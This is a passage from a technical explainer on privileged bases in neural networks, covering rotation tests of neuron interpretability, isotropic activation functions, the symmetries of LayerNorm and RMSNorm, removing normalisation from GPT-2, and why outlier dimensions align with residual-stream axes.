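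They also made the basis more convergent by copying a trained network's early layers into a second network, freezing the copies, and training the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks significantly increased the correlation between the two networks' later neurons, both in ConvNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. In the ConvNeXt networks, it also reduced the error when they joined the two networks directly, with no connecting layer.

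One possible reason is that residual connections carry the early layers' coordinates forward, giving the later layers a shared set of axes. If so, the starting coordinates could be partly arbitrary and still determine the directions of the later features. A description of one neuron may therefore not apply to any single neuron in a second network, even if both networks have a privileged basis and the same accuracy.

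### Whether neurons mean more than random directions

The penalties show that the axes matter to the computation, but not that people can understand what each axis represents. Two well-known papers seem to conflict on this point. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that many directions in a layer's activation space seem to have a coherent meaning, which counts against giving special attention to single neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found that neurons and directions close to them match human concepts more often than random directions do.

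Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of images with labels marking the pixels that belong to particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method marks the places where the activation is in the top 0.5% of that channel's values, and enlarges the marked areas to the size of the image. It then scores the channel against each concept by dividing the overlap between the marked and labelled areas by the total area covered by either. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 200 and they share 30, the score is 30/270, or 0.11. A channel counts as interpretable if its score for some concept is above 0.04.

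That threshold is low, so a channel labeled "dog detector" can miss most dogs and often respond to other things. The method does suit a ReLU layer in one respect, since multiplying a channel by 3 doesn't change its score. This is because the method ranks each activation only against others from the same channel.

Bau and colleagues rotated the activation vectors of the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and counted the interpretable channels again. They used a random rotation Q and smaller rotations Qᵅ, where α ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of interpretable channels fell as α increased. The rotations preserved the information in the layer, so the drop came only from reading that information along different axes.

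The two findings are compatible because random directions can look coherent to a person while matching fewer of the labelled concepts than neurons do. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cats. The direction halfway between them responds to both, and a person who sees its strongest examples might reasonably describe them as pets. A test against fixed labels would give that direction a lower score for "dog" than the first neuron gets. The rotation test is better for comparing neurons with other directions because it applies the same criterion to both, but its result depends on which concepts are in the list.

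Godfrey and colleagues asked whether the activation function is responsible for the neurons' advantage. They rotated the outputs of residual blocks in three networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Activation function on the residual output | Interpretable channels as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

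The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful comparison because it differs from the standard design mainly in lacking the ReLU. It still reached 76.1% accuracy. The result fits the prediction that neurons are not privileged when no activation function acts on them.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Both networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable channels in any basis, so the rotation had less of an advantage to remove. The theory also doesn't explain the increase in ConvNeXt. If every direction were equivalent, a random rotation should make no difference on average, so an increase suggests the original axes were worse than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar increase at a convolution inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50 and called the effect surprising.

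### Turning the activation function's axes

Removing an activation function changes what a network can compute as well as its axes. A cleaner experiment keeps the function and turns its axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with tanh, which squashes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron separately. The turned version first measures the activation vector x along a different set of perpendicular unit vectors bᵢ, applies tanh to those measurements, and puts the vector back together:

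σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ.

If the function makes activations gather around the neurons, then after we rotate the bᵢ, the activations should gather around the bᵢ instead. They should stay around the neurons if the cause is unrelated to the function.

Bird's method for finding out resembles sweeping a spotlight around a dark room and counting the dust particles in its beam. It takes two of the function's axes, which define a plane, and rotates a direction through the plane. At each angle θ, it records the share of activation vectors that lie within a cone around that direction:

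f(θ) = (number of activation vectors d with d · s(θ) ≥ ε |d|) / (number of activation vectors).

Here s(θ) is the unit vector along the beam. With ε = 0.9, the cone includes everything within about 26 degrees of it. If activations gather around the axes, the share inside the cone rises each time the beam passes an axis. If they are spread evenly, the share stays constant. The method repeats this for every pair of axes.

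The networks were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the picture from it. Bird analysed this list instead of a classifier's output layer, where each neuron stands for a class by design. To remove other possible causes of special axes, Bird used networks with no normalisation, started them from weights that favoured no direction, and trained them by gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't adapt separately to each weight. The main example also had no activation function before the compressed layer, so tanh had not yet squashed the values and any clustering there had to come from the learned weights.

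In that example, the network compressed images of handwritten digits to 24 numbers. The activation function had 24 rotated axes, or 48 directions counting both ends of each axis. Before training, few activations fell in the beam at any angle. After training, the share of activations in the beam rose as the beam neared one of the function's axes and fell as the beam moved away. The peaks reached about 90% of the test images in some planes but were close to zero in many others, so the network seemed to use only some of the axes.

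Bird repeated the measurement on a network that compresses its input to 10 numbers, using three sets of axes. The measurement showed a clear, regular signal along the activation function's axes and none along random axes. Along the ordinary neuron axes, it showed one small peak that didn't fit the expected pattern. This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of image classifiers, because the clusters moved with the axes while the function's form stayed the same.

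The activations didn't always lie on the axes, however. Bird also generalised tanh to sets of directions that are not perpendicular. With 25 evenly spread directions in 24 dimensions, activations gathered between the directions in small networks and along them in larger ones. In one example with 40 directions in 10 dimensions, they gathered along the directions, and in another with 96 directions in 24 dimensions, they gathered between them. The activation function shaped the distribution, but its axes alone didn't predict where the activations would be densest.

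Some individual axes seemed to have a meaning. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one axis had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interprets it as separating sea and sky from woodland. But the experiments are weaker evidence of meaning than of clustering, because Bird picked these examples by hand, the interpretations are subjective, and other axes didn't vary with the type of picture.

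Bird's experiments also leave some doubt about larger networks. All the autoencoders were fully connected and compressed their inputs to very few numbers. For some of them, Bird had to widen the beam, to 53 degrees in one case, before a signal appeared. The activation functions were versions of tanh rather than ReLU, although both act along fixed axes.

### Activation functions that privilege no axis

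Turning the axes shows that clusters can follow them. It doesn't show whether the clusters would form without any axes. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, therefore compared tanh with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

f(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|.

This is the length-based nonlinearity of the rotating image features, applied to a whole layer instead of to pairs of coordinates. It squashes the vector's length and keeps its direction. The difference shows up in two vectors of the same length, 1.41:

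| Input | Ordinary tanh | Tanh with axes turned by 45 degrees | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) | (0.89, 0), length 0.89 | (1.08, 0), length 1.08 | (0.89, 0), length 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | (0.76, 0.76), length 1.08 | (0.63, 0.63), length 0.89 | (0.63, 0.63), length 0.89 |

Ordinary tanh shortens a vector along a neuron axis more than an equally long vector between the axes. Rotating the axes tanh acts along swaps the two results, and isotropic tanh gives both outputs the same length. With either of the first two functions, some directions might be more useful to the network than others during training, which would encourage activations to gather along them, whereas isotropic tanh provides no such encouragement.

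For this comparison, Bird replaced the rotating beam with a flat projection. The method splits each activation vector into a part in the plane of two axes and a part perpendicular to it. It keeps the vector if the part in the plane is more than 75% of the vector's length, which means the vector lies within about 41 degrees of the plane. Plotting the part in the plane shows lengths as well as angles, whereas the beam recorded only angles.

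Bird reports that activations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay spread out with the isotropic version. A comparison between versions of leaky ReLU supported the same conclusion, so the effect isn't specific to tanh. An isotropic network can still form clusters if the data has them, and its biases can place activations in particular regions. Unevenness is therefore evidence of the activation function's effect only when the pattern repeats around the function's axes.

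If this holds for larger networks, some of the structure researchers find on single neurons comes from the choice of activation function rather than from the data. Preliminary results also linked the clusters to a higher reconstruction error. But removing the axes may make networks harder to interpret, since many interpretability methods rely on well-separated clusters, and Bird warns that isotropic networks could be harder to audit.

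Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses the freedom to rotate a layer's axes when its activation function is isotropic. Isotropic functions change only a vector's length, so they commute with every rotation, including those that ReLU doesn't commute with. Isotropic tanh doesn't allow the rescaling that ReLU does, because tripling one neuron changes the vector's length, and tanh doesn't change in proportion to that length.

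We can use this freedom to simplify a layer. Any weight matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. This is the singular value decomposition. Leaving out the biases, a network with three weight matrices and an isotropic function f between them satisfies

W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f(Λ f(QᵀW₁x)).

The first and third matrices absorb the rotations, so each neuron on one side of the middle layer connects to only one neuron on the other. For example, if the middle matrix has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces its four weights with two connections of strengths 2 and 1. With ReLU, the same change of axes would alter the network's output.

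A connection with a strength near zero contributes little, so Bird proposes removing such connections to shrink a network and adding inactive ones to let it grow. Simplifying one layer uses up the freedom to rotate on both sides of it, so only every other layer can be simplified this way. With three layers of 100 neurons each, 67% of the parameters remain. In very deep and wide networks, the share approaches 50%, and the function stays the same apart from rounding errors.

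The simplified axes are special only because they fit the learned weights. They can change whenever training changes those weights, and the activation function does not depend on them. Bird also cautions that an isotropic version of a successful function such as tanh may not work as well as the original.

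## Adding a constant to an activation vector, or rescaling it

Suppose a layer's activation vector x is the input to a next layer that computes Wx + c. If we add the same vector b to every x, the next layer computes Wx + Wb + c. Replacing its bias c with c − Wb restores the original output. For example, with weights (1, −1) and a bias of 0, the vector (3, 1) gives 2. Adding (10, 4) to the vector gives (13, 5), which raises the output to 8. Changing the bias to −6 returns the output to 2.

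Adding a constant vector b to every activation vector x moves the origin but doesn't favour any axes. Rotating the shifted vectors gives R(x + b) = Rx + Rb, which is the rotated representation shifted by a different constant. We can therefore shift the vectors just as freely in any basis. The same is true of multiplying every vector by one positive number, which the next layer can cancel by dividing its weights by that number.

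If we add a constant to an activation vector or rescale it, we have to adjust the next layer to compensate. Some operations make this unnecessary because certain shifts or rescalings don't change their output. Whether this invariance makes any direction special depends on the operation.

### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and softmax on three vectors

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For a vector x with d coordinates,

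LayerNorm(x) = (x − μ1)/σ and RMSNorm(x) = x/√(|x|²/d),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and **1** = (1, 1, …, 1) is the all-ones vector. Both usually go on to multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and LayerNorm then adds a learned bias. Softmax raises e to the power of each coordinate and divides the results by their sum. Without gains and biases, the three operations give:

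| Operation | (1, 2, 3) | (11, 12, 13) | (10, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |
| RMSNorm | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (0.91, 1.00, 1.08) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) |
| Softmax | (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) | (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |

Adding 10 to every coordinate raises the mean by 10, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so its output doesn't change. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation and the root mean square by 10, so the factor cancels in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. In softmax, adding 10 multiplies every exponential and their sum by e¹⁰, so the factor cancels. Multiplying by 10 widens the gaps between the coordinates and gives nearly all the weight to the largest.

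The constant that LayerNorm removes can differ between activation vectors, but it must be the same in every coordinate of a given vector. For example, adding (10, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 3) changes the output to (1.41, −0.83, −0.58). In practice, both normalisation layers also add a tiny number under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling a very short vector slightly changes their output.

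### The case for dropping the mean

A common explanation for LayerNorm's success was that it is invariant to both shifts and rescaling. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that only the invariance to rescaling matters. They argued that subtracting the mean doesn't reduce the variance of activations or gradients.

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" compares LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which omits centring, on several tasks. One is English-to-German translation with a recurrent network, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On one test set the network scored 23.4 without normalisation, 23.6 with LayerNorm and 23.7 with RMSNorm. On another, the scores were 21.7, 22.6 and 22.4. A thousand training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. These results show that the networks could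 do without centring, but not why normalisation helped them.

Many language models use RMSNorm, including T5, Chinchilla, Llama and Qwen2.5, while GPT-2, BERT and the original vision transformer use LayerNorm. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) caution that dropping LayerNorm's mean subtraction may lose some of the training benefits that earlier research found.

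### Folding the extra steps into the weights

A model can get the effect of centring without subtracting the mean at every normalisation step. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix M = I − **11**ᵀ/d, which turns (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1). Because this step is linear, earlier layers can do it in advance. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, show how to do this when each block normalises its own copy of the residual stream before using it. They centre the embeddings and apply M to the weights and biases of every layer that adds to the stream. Every vector in the stream then has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result. The model's output doesn't change, since LayerNorm would have removed the mean anyway.

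The last coordinate of a vector with mean zero is minus the sum of the others, so we can discard it without losing information. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that a LayerNorm transformer with d coordinates in its residual stream is equivalent to one with d − 1.

Guo and colleagues extend the method to other architectures. They trace back from a LayerNorm through any additions and multiplications by a single number. If every path leads to a linear layer, that layer can do the centring. A ReLU on a path generally prevents this, because it changes the mean of a centred vector.

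Gains and biases fold into the layer after the normalisation. If y is the normalised vector, γ the gains and β the biases, the next layer computes

W(diag(γ)y + β) + c = (W diag(γ))y + (Wβ + c).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with new weights and a new bias. For example, gains of (2, 1, 0.5) followed by weights of (1, 1, 4) have the same effect as weights of (2, 1, 2) alone. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of folding to turn the LayerNorms of vision transformers into RMSNorms.

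### One special direction in LayerNorm, none in RMSNorm

In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe LayerNorm without gains and biases as removing a vector's component along the all-ones direction, then rescaling the rest to length √d.

LayerNorm commutes with any rotation R that leaves the all-ones vector **1** in place. Such a rotation doesn't change the mean μ, because **1**ᵀRx = (Rᵀ**1**)ᵀx = **1**ᵀx. Subtracting the mean from Rx gives R(x − μ**1**), which has the same length as x − μ**1**, so LayerNorm divides both by the same number. For example, a half turn about the all-ones direction takes (0, 0, 3) to (2, 2, −1), which mixes all three coordinates. LayerNorm turns these two vectors into (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41), and the same half turn takes the first result to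 the second.

A matrix applied after LayerNorm generally cannot reproduce the effect of other rotations applied before it. LayerNorm turns (1, 1, 1) into zeros, because every coordinate equals the mean. If we first rotate the first two coordinates by a quarter turn, the vector becomes (−1, 1, 1), and LayerNorm gives (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71), which no matrix can produce from zeros.

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, calculates how much freedom this leaves. Rotations that fix one direction in d dimensions have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates in its residual stream, that is 293,761, compared with 294,528 for all rotations.

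The all-ones direction makes the same angle with every neuron's axis, about 88 degrees in 768 dimensions, so it gives no reason to prefer one neuron to another. LayerNorm treats all directions alike within the 767 dimensions perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so it privileges that one direction without privileging a basis.

RMSNorm without gains has no privileged direction. Like isotropic tanh, it changes only a vector's length, so it commutes with every rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models in fewer bits, uses this to rotate a model's activations without changing the model's output.

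### Gains that stay in place

Both results assume that we have folded the gains into the next layer. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out what happens if they stay in the normalisation layer. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, so the first axis is stretched. After a 45-degree turn, the layer would have to stretch a diagonal direction, which separate gains for each coordinate can't do. We can still swap the axes if we swap their gains too, or reverse the sign of a coordinate and keep its gain. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, RMSNorm allows reorderings and sign changes but no other rotations. LayerNorm allows only reordering and reversing all the signs at once, because reversing just one sign would change the mean.

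Sweeney applied random changes of the allowed kinds to seven models, and the models' output scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Reversing signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by 105.8.

The signs matter when people move parts of one model to another. Sweeney took small weight changes that adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B to a classification task, then reordered the model's coordinates and reversed some of their signs. Reordering the weight changes and reversing their signs to match kept accuracy at 94.4%. Reordering them without reversing any signs reduced accuracy to 52.3%, no better than the model without the adaptation.

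Folding the gains restores the freedom to rotate, so these restrictions come from how the model stores its parameters rather than from the function it computes. But training adjusts each gain separately, which could give the axes a special role. This is one reason to test LayerNorm as a possible cause of outlier dimensions.

### BatchNorm and softmax

In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per channel, LayerNorm normalises each row. Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) normalises each column, using that channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. During training, we can therefore add the same vector to every row without changing BatchNorm's output, even if the vector isn't a multiple of the all-ones vector. We can also multiply each channel by its own positive number. But rescaling a single row by a positive number changes BatchNorm's output, though not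 LayerNorm's.

BatchNorm singles out the channel axes because it divides each channel by that channel's own standard deviation. For example, a batch might contain four vectors at the corners of a rectangle: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). BatchNorm divides the first channel by 3 and the second by 1, which turns the rectangle into a square. If we first rotate the vectors by 45 degrees, both channels have a standard deviation of 2.24, so BatchNorm shrinks the rectangle without changing its shape.

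A later matrix could turn one result into the other for this batch, but a different batch would generally need a different matrix. After training, BatchNorm uses fixed means and standard deviations, so it becomes a linear map plus a constant. Guo and colleagues note that we can then fold it into the previous layer. By itself, BatchNorm therefore gives the axes a special role only during training.

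Softmax also depends on the axes, since it applies the exponential to each coordinate separately. But these axes already have a fixed meaning, because each coordinate is the score of one possible next token or, in an attention head, of one earlier token. Moving along the all-ones direction in this space raises every score equally, so it does not change the probabilities. This direction is unrelated to the all-ones direction in the residual stream.

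### How much of the residual stream points along all-ones

RMSNorm would have an advantage over LayerNorm if models stored useful information along the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes. Gupta and colleagues checked this by running a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measuring the angle between the residual stream vectors and the all-ones direction. In six models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, which use RMSNorm, the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so the vectors had almost no component in that direction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant.

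In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 90 degrees shows only that the all-ones direction is not unusually important. The LayerNorm models would also have gained nothing from storing information there, because their normalisation layers would have removed it. The Llama results are more informative, since those models could have used the direction.

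GPT-2 XL was the exception, with an average angle of 101.5 degrees. Subtracting the mean therefore removes a component about 20% of the vector's length in that model, compared with the 2.5% typically expected for a random direction in its 1,600 dimensions. We also can't tell from an angle measured after training whether centring helped the model to train.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether trained models need normalisation at all. They replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation, which differs for each token, with a fixed average. The mean subtraction, gains and biases remained, but these are linear or constant and can fold into other layers. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model beyond repair, so they removed one at a time and trained the model further after each step.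 As a control, they gave other copies the same amount of extra training with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the prediction error on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where lower is better:

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

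The differences are small, but more training didn't remove them. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average error of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out text containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, the gap shrank to 0.025.

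Removing the division also allows more changes of basis. With LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a change of basis must preserve relative lengths, which limits it to rotations and isotropic scaling. Without them, only linear operations and constants act directly on the residual stream, so any invertible matrix can change the basis.

Removing LayerNorm also makes the model easier to analyse. Researchers often estimate how much one attention head contributes to the output by treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, although removing the head would change it. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average true effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the divisor is fixed.

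### Length as a signal of confidence

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. Baroni and colleagues traced part of this to "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have large output weights but raise or lower all the output scores by about the same amount. Softmax cancels that change, but the neurons' output can also lengthen the residual vector. The final LayerNorm then divides everything by a larger number, which makes the prediction less confident. Halving the scores (1, 2, 3), for example, lowers the largest probability from 0.67 to 0.51. Fixing each of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value increased the error of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, where the vector's length no longer changes the divisor.

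Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found that the final normalisation layer also prevents a model from reducing its training error by lengthening its last activation vector. Once a model gives the correct token the highest score, multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 reduces the error. If the third token is correct, changing the scores from (1, 2, 3) to (10, 20, 30) lowers the error from 0.41 to 0.00005. Without the final normalisation layer, lengthening the vector scales up the scores in this way. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the layer during training, the scores grew rapidly. A penalty for departing from a target length largely prevented this.

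They trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, and phased out the normalisation during training. With the length penalty, removing every normalisation layer except the final one raised the error by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing that one too raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a model the size of GPT-2 with a different attention function, where replacing all 25 normalisation layers raised the error by only 0.0087. The largest model in any of these experiments, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show whether much larger models could lose their normalisation with so little increase in error.

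## Rotating the residual stream of a transformer

Only addition and normalisation act directly on a transformer's residual stream. Every attention or MLP layer reads the stream through one set of weights and writes its result back through another, and these weights can absorb a change of basis. We can therefore rotate the stream, adjust all of these weights to compensate, and leave the model's output unchanged.

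To derive this, let x be the stream's vector for one token. It starts as the token's embedding, e. Each layer then computes

x ← x + W_out g(W_in N(x)),

where N is the normalisation, W_in reads from the stream and W_out writes to it. The function g stands for everything inside the layer, such as an MLP's activation function or attention's averaging over tokens. After the last layer, the output matrix W_U turns N(x) into a score for each possible next token.

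Suppose we choose an orthogonal matrix R and replace e with Re, W_in with W_inRᵀ, W_out with RW_out, and W_U with W_URᵀ. The stream then starts as Rx instead of x. If N commutes with R, as RMSNorm without gains does, the layer computes W_inRᵀN(Rx) = W_inRᵀRN(x) = W_inN(x), as before. It then adds R times its old output, so the stream leaving the layer is also R times its old value. The same argument applies to every later layer, and W_URᵀ cancels the last R, so the logits stay the same.

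The table follows a quarter turn through a layer with one ReLU neuron and no normalisation:

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Reading weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Value of the neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Writing weights | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Stream after the layer | (3, 9) | (−9, 3) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Score | 12 | 12 |

The neuron's value is 4 in both versions because the reading weights undo the rotation before ReLU is applied. The MLP's neurons therefore keep their privileged basis, and only the residual stream between the layers can be rotated freely.

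### One rotation for the whole model

Elhage and colleagues made this argument in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in 2021. Their later paper, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, states it for any full-rank matrix, but that version holds only without normalisation. As the previous section showed, RMSNorm limits the choice to orthogonal matrices and isotropic scaling, and LayerNorm also requires the rotation to leave the all-ones direction in place. In both cases, we first have to fold the normalisation gains into the next layer.

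The rotation must also be the same at every layer, because a residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, and the sum makes sense only if both use the same coordinates. Van Nierop derives this for LayerNorm transformers, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, makes the same point for RMSNorm. The embeddings and the output matrix must use the same R too.

van Nierop also shows how to remove this restriction. If we put an extra matrix in each residual connection, it can translate between the coordinates before and after the layer, so each layer can have its own rotation. An ordinary transformer has the identity matrix in these places.

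For the smallest GPT-2, van Nierop counts 1,473,409 directions in which the parameters can move without changing the output, about 1.3% of the parameter count. Rotations of the residual stream account for a fifth of these. The rest come from the attention heads, where queries and keys can change together.

### Outlier dimensions

If any rotation of the stream works equally well, there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along one coordinate. A feature in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would typically change each one by about 2.8.

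In large trained transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues set out to explain why these outliers lie along the coordinate axes, not what they represent.

They studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. Following Dettmers, they counted a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. They ran 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and counted the coordinates in each layer that held an outlier at least once. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates, or about 2% to 5% of the total, and the number grew from earlier to later layers. Other thresholds gave similar results.

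### Why the kurtosis should be 3

A count of outliers depends on the threshold, so they also measured kurtosis. For the d coordinates of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

The fourth power gives large values much more weight than the second power does, so a few extreme coordinates raise the result sharply.

If the basis is arbitrary, an activation vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian. To choose a random direction, we can draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to the length we want. This makes every direction equally likely, because the distribution looks the same after any rotation. The coordinates of a feature in a random direction therefore look like draws from a Gaussian. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such features, and a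 sum of independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian, so its coordinates should look Gaussian too.

A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the last coordinate is 20. The average fourth power is about 128 and the average square about 1.31, so the kurtosis is about 74. If we rotate the vector at random, the large value spreads over all the coordinates and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

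Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found it far above 3 in their model. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the recorded activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation preserved all the information in the activations, so the high value came from the choice of axes.

A high kurtosis doesn't show that most features lie along the axes, because a few outlier dimensions alone could produce it. In this example, one coordinate in 1,280 is enough to raise the kurtosis from 3 to 74.

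### Looking for the cause

Ordinary LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The new model performed as well as the original. Its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm did not cause the outliers.

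Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. With three significant digits, for example, 500 + 0.3 is still 500. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might avoid this loss by keeping large and small features in different coordinates.

The trained RMSNorm model did not need its original axes, even with rounding. In exact arithmetic a rotation should make no difference to this model, which allowed a direct test. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. On average this raised the prediction error, but by a tiny amount compared with the original error of about 3.02, and by much less than the variation between models trained from different random starting points.

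Rounding could still have mattered during training, when the model computes gradients, which also vary widely in size. To test this, the researchers trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the shared-rotation model, every layer read from the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through that rotation's transpose, so the layers all computed in one set of coordinates while the stream used another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models could represent the same functions as the original.

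Both also trained about as well. Their errors differed slightly from the original's early on, but the differences disappeared within about a billion tokens. The kurtosis differed much more:

| Model | In the stream's coordinates | In the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without the rotation |
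| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The result for the shared rotation is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause the outliers. If the model needed to keep large and small features apart when adding layer outputs, the outliers should have appeared in the coordinates where that addition takes place, but they appeared in the layers' coordinates.

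The independent rotations show that the outliers depend on many layers sharing the same axes. If one layer writes a large value along one of its own axes, that value is spread over all of the next layer's axes. The layers therefore can't build up an outlier together, and a single layer produces only a small effect.

### The optimiser as the remaining suspect

Adam, the optimiser used in most transformer training, scales each weight's updates separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient. Its behaviour therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) states that a general rotation of the axes changes how Adam behaves, while reordering them or reversing their signs does not.

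This fits the results for the added rotations. The shared-rotation model stores its weights in the layers' coordinates, where the outliers appeared. With independent rotations, the weights of different layers use unrelated coordinates, so Adam has no common set of axes to favour.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely remaining explanation, but did not claim to have proved it. They reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives, and some mechanism they hadn't thought of could also depend on the axes. None of these experiments changed the optimiser.

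### A rotated model still works

The experiments suggest that training aligns a transformer's activations with the axes of its residual stream, even though the function the model computes does not depend on those axes. If we rotate the residual stream of a trained model and compensate in its weights, the model gives the same output, but its large activation values are spread over many coordinates. Engineers use such rotations to remove outliers before rounding a model's numbers.

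Some later accounts merge the two statements. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites van Nierop and the 2023 experiments for the claim that training breaks the stream's rotational symmetry. In a blog post on the same work, Guda writes that a rotated model with rotated weights should compute the same function, then adds, "that's not the way trained models work".

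Van Nierop proves that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes, whatever its weights are, so the rule applies before, during and after training. Elhage and colleagues had confirmed this on a trained model in 2023, a year before the proof. Training does break the symmetry in a weaker sense. The rotated versions of a model all compute the same function, but training tends to find those with large values on a few coordinates.

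### The output matrix as a reference

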